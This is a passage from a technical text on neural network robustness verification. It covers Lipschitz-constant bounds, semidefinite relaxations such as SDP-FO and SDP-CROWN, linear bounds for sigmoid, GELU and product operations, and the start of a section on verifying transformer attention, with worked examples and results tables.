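The simplest way to find a valid L is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, and a weight matrix multiplies distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. So L ≤ ‖W_N‖₂ ⋯ ‖W₁‖₂. For a single margin, a verifier can tighten the bound as it did for interval bounds earlier, by replacing √2·‖W_N‖₂ with the length of w_c − w_k, the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix.

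In the example, the first layer and the output weights (1, 1) each have norm √2, so L = 2. The output is 0 at the centre of the disc, which gives −2 ≤ y ≤ 2. The upper bound is exact, but the true minimum is 0. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output changes but not in which direction, so the bounds must allow a fall of 2 as well as a rise of 2. The constant is less useful on the original square, because the smallest disc containing the square has radius √2, which gives y ≤ 2√2 ≈ 2.83. For an ℓ∞ ball in n dimensions, the same conversion loosens the bound by a factor of √n.

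### Tighter constants

The product can be far too large when successive layers stretch different directions. Take

y = 10·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(10x₂)

The first layer has norm 10 and the second has norm √101, so the product is about 100.5. But the gradient is never longer than (10, 10), which has length √200 ≈ 14.1.

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard. LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, computes an upper bound that accounts for how the layers interact. Suppose the input changes by Δx, and write Δz_j and Δh_j for the resulting changes in neuron j's pre-activation and output. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input, and no further, so Δh_j(Δz_j − Δh_j) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for multipliers λ_j ≥ 0 and the smallest L that satisfy

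L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² − 2 Σ_j λ_j Δh_j(Δz_j − Δh_j) ≥ 0 for every Δx and Δh

For changes the network can produce, the sum is non-negative, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. The left side is a quadratic function of Δx and Δh. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix M is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Optimizing a linear objective under such a condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard solvers can handle when it is small.

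For the network above, λ₁ = 200, λ₂ = 2 and L² = 200 turn the left side into a sum of squares:

200(Δx₁ − Δh₁)² + 200(Δx₂ − Δh₂/10)² + (10Δh₁ − Δh₂)²

This is never negative, so it proves the exact constant, √200.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions, with one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, or additional multipliers for pairs of neurons. The last was supposed to be the most accurate, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that it is unsound. They built a small network that closely follows a cosine curve, whose steepest slope is 1, and found that the paired version accepts any positive constant as a Lipschitz bound. The error is the assumption that the difference between two neurons obeys the same slope rule as each neuron. If one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, the first input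 rises more, yet only the second output changes. The version with one multiplier per neuron is sound, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses that one.

The semidefinite program grows with the network. For one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, the per-neuron version took about 12 minutes. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about the same time, but only by cutting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their Lipschitz constants, which loses some precision. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) instead splits the one large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. A later method, ECLipsE, works through the layers one at a time, and according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural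 Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its memory use does not grow with depth.

A constant that holds everywhere can also be too large for the inputs around one image. In the disc of radius 1 around (−2, 0), both neurons of the example are off and the output is constant, so the local constant is 0 although the global one is 2. On a convex region, the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is a valid local constant. For a ReLU network the Jacobian is

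J(x) = W_N D_{N−1} W_{N−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁

where each D_i is diagonal, with 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. If a neuron is unstable on the region, its entry can be anything from 0 to 1. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) treats the computation of J as a network in its own right and applies linear bound propagation to it. An earlier method, RecurJac, is the special case that uses looser interval bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) puts the same information into a semidefinite program by giving each neuron its own range of slopes, and its bounds approach the norm of the exact Jacobian as the region shrinks.

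### Networks built to have a small constant

Developers who can choose the network can avoid most of this work. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its norm is 1. If every layer is orthogonal or nearly so, the product of norms is about 1 and close to the true Lipschitz constant. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that developers can enforce orthogonality with little extra training time by rewriting the weights as a differentiable function of other parameters. It applies the resulting certificates to networks that label every pixel of an image. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes an architecture in which penalizing the norm product during training also makes the bound tight.

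*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of such designs. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to between one and two billion parameters and improves verified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks at a Euclidean radius of 1. On CIFAR-10 it beats earlier designs on every measure except verified accuracy at radius 108/255, where an older network with 136 million parameters reaches 49.0%. That older network classifies 71.6% of unperturbed images correctly, so certification clearly lowers ordinary accuracy.

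*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations. Randomized smoothing certifies a new classifier that averages the original classifier's outputs over random noise. Neither approach can certify an existing network unchanged.

### A semidefinite relaxation of the network

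For an existing network, a semidefinite program can bound the margin directly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h(h − z) = 0

The last condition forces h to be 0 or z, and the first two then make it the larger of those values. Quadratic constraints also describe the input set. The unit disc is x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and the interval l ≤ x ≤ u is x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. This formulation is exact but not convex, and relaxing it takes three steps.

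1. Collect the variables in a vector v = (1, x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂) and form the moment matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of v.
2. Rewrite each condition in terms of P. For example, h₁² = z₁h₁ becomes P[h₁h₁] = P[x₁h₁] + P[x₂h₁], which is linear in P.
3. Require P to be positive semidefinite with a 1 in its top-left corner. A matrix of the form vvᵀ also has rank one, but that condition is not convex, so drop it.

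Dropping the rank condition leaves a semidefinite program whose maximum is at least the true maximum. Every matrix that passes step 3 is a table of averages for some random vector, so the relaxed program requires the conditions to hold on average rather than at a single point.

This is still enough to link the two neurons in the example. If h_j² = z_jh_j on average, then (2h_j − z_j)² and z_j² have the same average. Summing the squares over the two neurons gives z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²), which is at most 2 on the disc. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the averages of 2h₁ − z₁ and 2h₂ − z₂ add up to at most √2·√2 = 2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, it follows that y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, and the bound of 2 is exact.

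On the original square, x₁² + x₂² can reach 2, and the same steps give y ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. This proves y < 2.5 without splitting, whereas relaxing each ReLU separately with a triangle cannot give a bound below 3. Raghunathan and colleagues use this same two-neuron network to show the advantage of semidefinite programs over linear programs.

For a single neuron, however, the triangle is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation. If z lies in [−1, 4], the triangle limits h to 0.8 at z = 0, while the semidefinite relaxation allows values up to 1. The semidefinite program's advantage comes entirely from treating neurons jointly, so the advantage increases with width. For a hidden layer of n neurons with n inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the triangle bound on the sum of the outputs grows at least as fast as n², while the semidefinite bound, with high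 probability, grows no faster than n^1.5.

They tested the relaxation on three fully connected MNIST networks with ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that each method failed to certify and the share on which an attack succeeded.

| Network's training | Triangle linear program | Semidefinite program | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks | 100% | 18% | 9% |
| With a bound on the gradient | 97% | 20% | 15% |
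| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 22% | 20% | 18% |

The semidefinite program certified slightly more images even on the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method to suit the linear program. The 100% in the first row exaggerates the difference, because that row's network has several hidden layers and both programs took its pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, although linear bounds were already available. The semidefinite program also depends on such bounds, and it failed on more than 90% of images without constraints from them.

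### Solving it without the matrix

Each certificate took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor. Interior-point methods, the usual solvers, need time that grows like n⁶ and memory that grows like n⁴, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, they need about 10 petabytes of memory.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, avoid storing the matrix by working with the dual problem. They attach a multiplier to each condition, as in the section on optimizing linear bounds. For fixed multipliers λ, the result is a quadratic function of all N activations together:

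c(λ) + ½ vᵀM(λ)v, with v = (1, a₁, …, a_N)

After rescaling, every activation lies in [−1, 1], so the squared length of v is at most N + 1. If μ is the largest eigenvalue of M(λ), then vᵀM(λ)v is at most μ times that squared length, and

margin of a rival class ≤ c(λ) + ½(N + 1)·max(μ, 0)

This bound is valid for any non-negative multipliers, so the solver, SDP-FO, can stop at any time. The full method has a second set of multipliers that makes the optimization smoother. SDP-FO repeats three steps.

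1. Estimate the eigenvector for μ with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products of M(λ) with a vector. Automatic differentiation computes each product in about the time of a few passes through the network.
2. Use the eigenvector to find the gradient of the bound with respect to the multipliers.
3. Take a step and replace any negative multiplier with zero.

Memory then grows only linearly with the number of neurons. The Lanczos estimate of μ can be slightly too low, which would make the bound unsound, so SDP-FO computes the reported bound with an exact eigenvalue routine. The exact routine takes five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for Lanczos.

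On an adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, SDP-FO reached 87.8% verified accuracy, compared with 0.4% for a linear program and an upper bound of 95.2% from attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network with radius 2/255, it reached 39.6%, compared with 5.8% for the linear program and an upper bound of 53.0%. Some images took up to three hours to process. Cutting planes with branch and bound have since done better for ℓ∞ balls. GCP-CROWN, which combines them, verified 47.5% on a CIFAR-10 network with the same upper bound.

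The semidefinite approach has a clearer advantage when the property is quadratic. Dathathri and colleagues certified that the output of an image generator stays within a given squared distance of the original image. SDP-FO succeeded for latent perturbations about 50 times as large as those interval bounds could handle. But its bounds became looser on larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with about two million parameters, it verified a robust accuracy of 32.8%, while attacks gave an upper bound of 64.0%.

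### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues use a semidefinite program small enough to solve by formula, one for each layer, and put the answer into ordinary back-substitution. Suppose the pre-activations z lie in a ball of radius ρ centred at zero, and the current bound has coefficients c on the ReLU outputs. For any choice of slopes g,

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂

where the minimum applies to each neuron separately. α-CROWN's bound has the same form but adds up the absolute values of the entries instead of taking their Euclidean length, and that sum can be up to √n times as large. Chiu and colleagues prove that no smaller correction is valid for the given slopes.

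We bound y from above in the example by bounding −y from below with c = (−1, −1). α-CROWN's slopes are g = (−½, −½), and ρ = √2. The correction is √2·√(¼ + ¼) = 1, which gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. For the lower bound, c = (1, 1) and g = (0, 0), so the correction is zero and y ≥ 0. Both bounds are exact, while the norm product gave [−2, 2].

When the ball is not centred at zero, the formula has one extra multiplier per layer, which gradient ascent tunes along with the slopes. A full semidefinite program has about n² such parameters per layer.

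On the 65,000-neuron network from the start of this section, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of images in 73 seconds each, and an attack gave an upper bound of 72.5%. LipSDP was too slow for that network. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, LipSDP took 1.7 hours to compute a Lipschitz constant and verified 39% of images, while SDP-CROWN verified 49%. LipSDP verified no more images than the norm product did, partly because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have a small norm product, which left LipSDP little to improve.

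SDP-CROWN is still looser than a full semidefinite program. On the one network small enough to run both, the full program verified 53% of images in about 18 minutes per image, close to the upper bound of 54% from attacks. SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image, and GCP-CROWN, which uses splitting and cuts, verified 41%.

### Geometric and functional loss

In a follow-up to SDP-CROWN, Chiu and colleagues traced the remaining looseness to geometric loss, from enclosing a layer's pre-activations in too large a set, and functional loss, from choosing a linear bound that is not the best for that set.

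α-CROWN has no functional loss within a layer, because its linear bounds are the best possible on a box. Its problem is the box. SDP-CROWN adds an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons, and this can also fit badly. A weight matrix might turn the ball into an ellipse ten units long and one unit wide, tilted at 45°. SDP-CROWN encloses that ellipse in a circle ten units across, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. In the two-neuron example the first layer happens to map the disc to another disc, so this loss does not arise.

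SDP-CROWN also has functional loss when the ellipsoid is not centred at zero. It keeps the slopes that α-CROWN computed for a box and changes only the constant term, but a line with a different slope may fit the smaller set better.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN addresses both losses. It represents the pre-activation set as Wx + b, with x in an ellipsoid that encloses the previous layer's outputs, which preserves the set's tilt and narrow directions. This description is exact for the first layer. The method also optimizes the slopes freely.

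For an input ball of radius 1, the method needs a number σ no smaller than the largest eigenvalue of Wᵀdiag(λ)W, where λ holds one multiplier per neuron. Computing with the full matrix at every step would be too slow. SDP-CROWN in effect uses ‖W‖₂² times the largest multiplier, which does not account for direction. The new method uses Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix from above by the largest value, over all rows, of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries. Rescaling the rows and columns can tighten this bound, so the method also optimizes the scaling. The bound is good when most of the matrix's weight is near the diagonal, as often happens for convolutions, where two inputs interact only if they appear in the same window. In the example, WᵀW is twice the identity matrix, so using equal multipliers does not loosen the bound.

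The table compares the methods on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and about 200,000 parameters. CNN-A-Adv was trained adversarially and has a norm product of 632. The other network's training kept its norm product down to 0.99.

| Method | CNN-A-Adv, radius 32/255 | Lipschitz-regularized CNN-A, radius 24/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0% | 39% |
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 7.5% |
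| β-CROWN with splitting | 12.5% | 20% |
| SDP-CROWN | 9% | 49% |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound | 49% | 54% |
| Attack bound | 63.5% | 55.5% |

The norm product fails on CNN-A-Adv because the margin condition would require the correct class to lead by about 112, compared with 0.13 for the regularized network at its radius. SDP-CROWN does well only on the regularized network because it uses the same norms to enclose later layers. The affine-image method adds only 2.5 percentage points on the regularized network but more than 30 on CNN-A-Adv, as we would expect if geometric loss were the main obstacle. It took about 25 seconds per image on CNN-A-Adv, or 49 with branch and bound.

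Regularization made the network easier to certify, but these results give no evidence that it made the network more robust than CNN-A-Adv. CNN-A-Adv classifies 70.5% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 62% for the regularized network, and its attack bound is higher even at the larger radius. Up to 14.5% of the images may be robust but unverified. The method supports only ReLU networks so far.

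When the architecture can be chosen freely, Lipschitz networks still give much better verified results on CIFAR-10. The 136-million-parameter network mentioned earlier also verifies 49%, but at a radius more than three times as large, and each certificate takes one pass through the network.

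## Bounding smooth activations and products

Most of the bounds so far rely on the two straight pieces of the ReLU. Many networks use curved activation functions instead, such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU, and some multiply or divide one neuron's value by another's. Back-substitution works as before, but each of these operations needs its own pair of linear bounds.

### Choose a slope, then shift the line

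Suppose we want an upper line for a function f on [l, u] and have already picked its slope m. The lowest valid line with that slope is mx + b, where

b = max over x in [l, u] of ( f(x) − mx )

Taking the minimum instead gives the lower line. If f is differentiable, the maximum is at l, at u, or at a point between them where f′(x) = m. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, build their method, SLiR, on this rule. For the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a formula gives the points with slope m:

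x = ln( s/(1 − s) ), with s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m)

There are at most two such points, so checking them and the two endpoints is enough to prove that a line is valid on the whole interval. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses a four-point check for S-shaped functions in zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a bound is valid without revealing anything else.

### S-shaped functions

The sigmoid is convex below zero and concave above it. The same rules cover tanh, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1.

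- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex. The chord between its endpoints is the upper line, and any tangent is a valid lower line.
- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave. The chord is the lower line, and any tangent is a valid upper line.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line is a tangent at some d > 0, but it must also stay above the curve at l. The limiting case passes through the left endpoint, so σ(d) − σ(l) = σ′(d)(d − l). Tangents from that d up to u are all valid. If the limiting d is greater than u, the chord is the upper line. The lower line follows by symmetry.

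The equation for d has no simple solution, so verifiers use binary search. Take l = −2 and u = 2, where σ(−2) = 0.119. The tangent at d = 1 has height 0.141 at z = −2, so it is valid and d can decrease. The tangent at d = 0.5 has height 0.035 there, which is too low. The search converges to d = 0.917 and gives

h ≤ 0.204z + 0.527

The search leaves a small error, so a sound implementation uses the endpoint of the final bracket that is known to be valid. At the other extreme, the tangent at z = 2 is h ≤ 0.105z + 0.671. It is exact at z = 2, where the first line gives 0.935 and the true value is 0.881, but it is much looser at z = −2. The corresponding lower lines are 0.204z + 0.473 and 0.105z + 0.329.

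### GELU, sine, division, roots and max pooling

GELU is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that range. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, treat it as S-shaped when the input interval lies on one side of zero. When the interval includes zero, the upper bound is the chord between the interval's endpoints. The lower bound is a tangent, and binary search finds the two limiting tangents, one through each endpoint. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) distinguishes more cases and gets significantly tighter starting bounds.

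For sine, Shi and colleagues first try the chord, then the S-shaped rules, in the same paper. If the interval contains several peaks and troughs, the valid lower tangents range from one that slopes down from the left endpoint to one that slopes up to the right endpoint, and they include the flat line at −1.

Functions that are convex or concave throughout can be bounded without a search. The square root is concave, so its chord is the lower line and any tangent at a positive point is an upper line. The computed lower bound on the quantity under the root may be negative even if the quantity never is, and a verifier must then raise that bound to zero. Division is multiplication by 1/y, which requires an interval for y that excludes zero. For positive y, 1/y is convex, so its chord is the upper line, which on [1, 2] is 1.5 − y/2.

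Max pooling returns the largest of several inputs. If one input's lower bound is at least every other input's upper bound, the result equals that input. Otherwise, each input is a valid lower bound. The maximum is a convex function, so any plane that bounds it from above at the corners of a box does so throughout the box. On [0, 1]², two such planes are 1 and x₁ + x₂. Their average, (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, is the triangle bound derived earlier by writing the maximum with a ReLU.

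### Products

Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. The differences x − l_x, u_x − x, y − l_y and u_y − y are never negative, so neither is the product of any two. Multiplying each difference in x by each difference in y gives the four McCormick bounds:

(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y
(u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y
(x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y
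(u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

On the unit square, these bounds reduce to xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y. At (0.5, 0.5) the product is 0.25, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. In general, the largest error on either side is a quarter of the box's area, so halving one input's range halves that error.

Back-substitution can use only one plane on each side. Both lower planes leave the same volume between the plane and the product, as do both upper planes, so minimizing volume does not determine which to use. Shi and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of each pair and optimize the weight, as α-CROWN does with slopes. The same bounds apply to the products in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and to attention, which the next section covers.

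McCormick bounds ignore any relation between x and y, so they can be loose when the two are related. This is called the dependency problem. For example, the bounds for x·x on [−1, 1] give a minimum of −1 instead of 0. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) gives the example of Swish, x·σ(x), on [−1.5, 5.5]. Bounding the sigmoid first and then the product gives the lower line −0.15x − 0.495. At x = 5.5, this line equals −1.32, while Swish is about 5.48.

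### What "tightest" means

Several lines may be valid for the same neuron, and researchers have disagreed about which is tightest. One common criterion is to minimize the area between the line and the curve. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, show that this can give a worse result at the output. Their example has the same first layer as the two-neuron network, with sigmoids in place of ReLUs, and its margin is equivalent to

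7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]

| Lines used | Bounds on the margin |
|---|---|
| Smallest area at each neuron | [−0.079, 6.073] |
| Tangents at the interval's endpoints | [0.177, 5.817] |
| Best choice for the whole network | [0.307, 5.693] |
| Exact range | [0.334, 5.666] |

The smallest-area lines fail to prove that the margin is positive, although they look much closer to the curve. (Zhang and colleagues rounded the coefficients first. Without rounding, the second row is [0.164, 5.836], and the order stays the same.)

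This is because the lower bound after substitution is smallest at (−1, −1), where z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 0. The first neuron needs a lower line that is exact at −2, which is the endpoint tangent. The second needs an upper line that is low at 0, which is the smallest-area line. Combining them gives 7 × 0.119 − 0.527 = 0.307. No rule applied to each neuron separately could produce both choices, because the two neurons have the same pre-activation interval.

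Zhang and colleagues also compared existing verifiers on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet, which minimizes area, certified the largest average radius on 13 networks, and DeepCert, which uses slightly different lines, did so on the other seven. Their average radii mostly differed by around 1%.

They propose a third criterion for their own tool, NeWise. Each line must be exact at the end of the interval that determines the neuron's range, and must have the smallest area among such lines. This criterion is provably the best choice for the whole network if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's first-layer weights share a sign. Every neuron then reaches its maximum at the same input, so the worst case is always at the ends of the intervals.

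On 22 sigmoid networks of this kind, NeWise certified average radii 2% to 96% larger than those of all three competitors. The paper's headline gain of 251% is in the standard deviation across images, not the average radius. Among networks with mixed weights, NeWise was better on all 11 convolutional networks but 5% to 12% worse than DeepCert and VeriNet on all nine fully connected ones, so no fixed rule was best on every network.

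The alternative is to optimize the final bound directly. Any tangent point in the valid range gives a sound line, so gradient ascent can adjust tangent points just as α-CROWN adjusts slopes. With one hidden layer, the pre-activation bounds are exact, and Zhang and colleagues use this method to find the best lines. With more layers, the problem is not convex, so gradient ascent may not find the best bound. SLiR optimizes the slope instead of the tangent point and recomputes the offset b at each step, which keeps every line sound.

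### Splitting a curve

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on each side, but a smooth function stays curved after a split. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the smallest possible area between linear upper and lower bounds is 0.219. Splitting at zero reduces the total area only to 0.163. A verifier may therefore need to split the same neuron repeatedly, and it has to choose where to split.

GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' method, chooses split points in advance. For each pair of bounds l and u on a grid from −5 to 5, it finds the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on both sides of the split. For products, it minimizes a volume instead. It stores the results in a table and looks up the nearest entry during verification. Building the table took one to two minutes for each of four activation functions and about 13 minutes for an LSTM. The same table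 can be used for every input to a model.

To decide which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the output bound. It updates the lines only for the operations that the neuron feeds, then replaces the neuron with a saved linear bound in the network's inputs, which skips the layers in between. An older rule for ReLU networks discarded the linear terms before reaching the input, which made its estimates less accurate.

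The next table shows how many of 100 properties were verified for CIFAR-10 networks with the layout 4 × 100 and ε = 1/255. Shi and colleagues had removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove and those that an attack disproved. Basic splitting uses an adapted ReLU rule and always splits at the midpoint.

| Activation | Optimized lines, no splitting | Basic splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
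| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 82 |

Most of the improvement over basic splitting came from choosing better neurons. Using the stored split points verified one more property each for sigmoid and tanh, four more for sine and eight more for GELU. Gains were small when the starting bounds were very loose. On two of the eight MNIST networks, which may not have been trained for robustness, splitting verified no additional properties.

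GenBaB also verified 22 of 23 properties of a neural network that plans power generation, compared with 16 without splitting. An attack disproved the remaining property. The properties involve both the network and the equations of the power grid, which contain sines, squares and products.

Shi and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper reported verifying 96 of 100 images on one sigmoid network, although their own attack showed that at most 92 could be robust. Some of the reported proofs must therefore be wrong. Comparing a verifier's results with an attack bound can reveal such errors without anyone inspecting the code.

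### Functions without a ready-made rule

A Taylor expansion gives bounds for any function with bounded second derivatives. On an interval with centre c and radius δ, if |f″| never exceeds M, then

f(x) = f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + r, with |r| ≤ Mδ²/2

For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the error term is ±0.19, much looser than the ±0.027 of the smallest-area lines. But halving the radius divides the error term by four, so the method works well with splitting. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses the multivariable version to prove that a network stays within ε of known equations of motion. Its method splits a box when the error term is too wide or when a counterexample is an artefact of the expansion. It handled systems with up to seven dimensions and avoids the general nonlinear solvers that limited earlier work.

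Paulsen and Wang's LinSyn needs only the function's definition. Like DeepG, it fits a line to samples with a linear program and then shifts the line to make it sound. A local optimizer estimates the shift, and the solver dReal tries to prove that the shifted line is valid. Each time the proof fails, LinSyn shifts the line a little further. Each pair of bounds typically takes less than a hundredth of a second to compute.

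Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with auto_LiRPA, a library that then bounded Swish and GELU one operation at a time. The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that each certified.

| Network | auto_LiRPA | LinSyn |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% |
| LSTM for film reviews, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% |

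LinSyn has no advantage on the last network because that network's products multiply two separate variables, so bounding them in pieces loses little precision. LinSyn was also slower on most networks, taking 796 seconds instead of 15 on the first.

Calling a solver for every neuron at every gradient step would take far too long. For functions without a formula for the points of slope m, SLiR instead approximates the function with straight pieces, then uses a limit on the function's slope to shift each piece until it is provably above or below the curve. It does this only once, and can then find the best offset for any new slope by checking the ends of the pieces. Kern and colleagues report verifying up to 7.8 times as many properties as state-of-the-art methods. For the functions that both SLiR and α-CROWN support, SLiR's rules take 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

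*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses a language model to write the bounding rules. A checker repairs invalid code, and a solver either proves a rule sound for all intervals or returns a counterexample. The next prompt includes the counterexample and a score for how badly the rule failed. Where handwritten rules existed, GPT-5's rules certified the same share of images. On small MNIST networks with ε = 0.005, its new rules certified 94% of correctly classified images for GELU but only 14% for ELU, an activation that is exponential below zero.

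The solver cannot handle GELU, so Gu and colleagues checked that rule by hand. Its linear bounds are valid, including the lower line x/2. However, GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before rising, and the published description takes the neuron's numeric range from the values at l and u, on the grounds that GELU always increases. On [−2, 0], the endpoint values are −0.05 and 0, so a verifier that followed the description would exclude values the neuron can take and could certify a false statement.

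## Bounding attention and transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, processes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. A token can be a word, part of a word or a patch of an image. Attention layers mix information between tokens by multiplying and dividing quantities that all depend on the input. A verifier can bound each of these operations with the rules from the previous section, but the errors build up quickly.

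### One attention head

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, the head takes three steps.

1. Compute a score for every token j: s_j = q_i·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.
2. Turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function: a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_l e^(s_l).
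3. Output the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_j v_j.

The layer multiplies the heads' outputs by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's vector. An ordinary feedforward network then processes each token separately. The layer also uses layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

Steps 1 and 3 each multiply two varying quantities. McCormick bounds treat these quantities as unrelated, but they are often related. For example, changing one token changes both its attention weight and its value.

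The softmax and layer normalization also divide by varying quantities. Suppose a head has two scores, both in [0, 1]. The numerator of a₁ lies in [1, 2.72] and the denominator in [2, 5.44], so dividing the intervals puts a₁ in [0.18, 1.36], although no weight can exceed 1. Dividing top and bottom by e^(s₁) gives

a₁ = 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

Each score now appears only once, and interval arithmetic returns the exact range, [0.27, 0.73].

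### Linear bounds in both directions

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends CROWN to build the first verifier for transformers. It bounds every product with one fixed McCormick plane on each side, and splits the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The lower bound on the exponential is a tangent line, which can fall below zero. When it does, the reciprocal has no finite bound. On [0, 4], for example, the tangent at the midpoint equals −7.4 at zero. The method therefore keeps the tangent point below l + 1, where l is the score's lower bound, so the line stays positive on the interval.

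Layer normalization involves squares, a square root, a reciprocal and a product. To get tighter bounds, Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from the models they verified. This change had little effect on accuracy, but it means their main certificates apply to a modified transformer.

Attention also makes back-substitution slower. Every output position depends on every input position, so for n tokens the verifier has to track coefficients for n² pairs of positions. Shi and colleagues use forward mode inside attention layers, keeping linear bounds only in terms of the words an attacker may change. In the other layers, they substitute backwards only to the previous attention layer, whose stored bounds are already in terms of the input. On a small model trained on Yelp reviews, forward mode alone certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds. Full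 back-substitution reached 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the combined method reached 0.946 in 26 seconds.

The next table gives average certified radii for sentiment classifiers with four attention heads per layer and vectors of length 256. Each certified radius defines a Euclidean ball within which one word's vector can move without changing the prediction. The last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the prediction. SST is a set of film reviews.

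| Dataset | Layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

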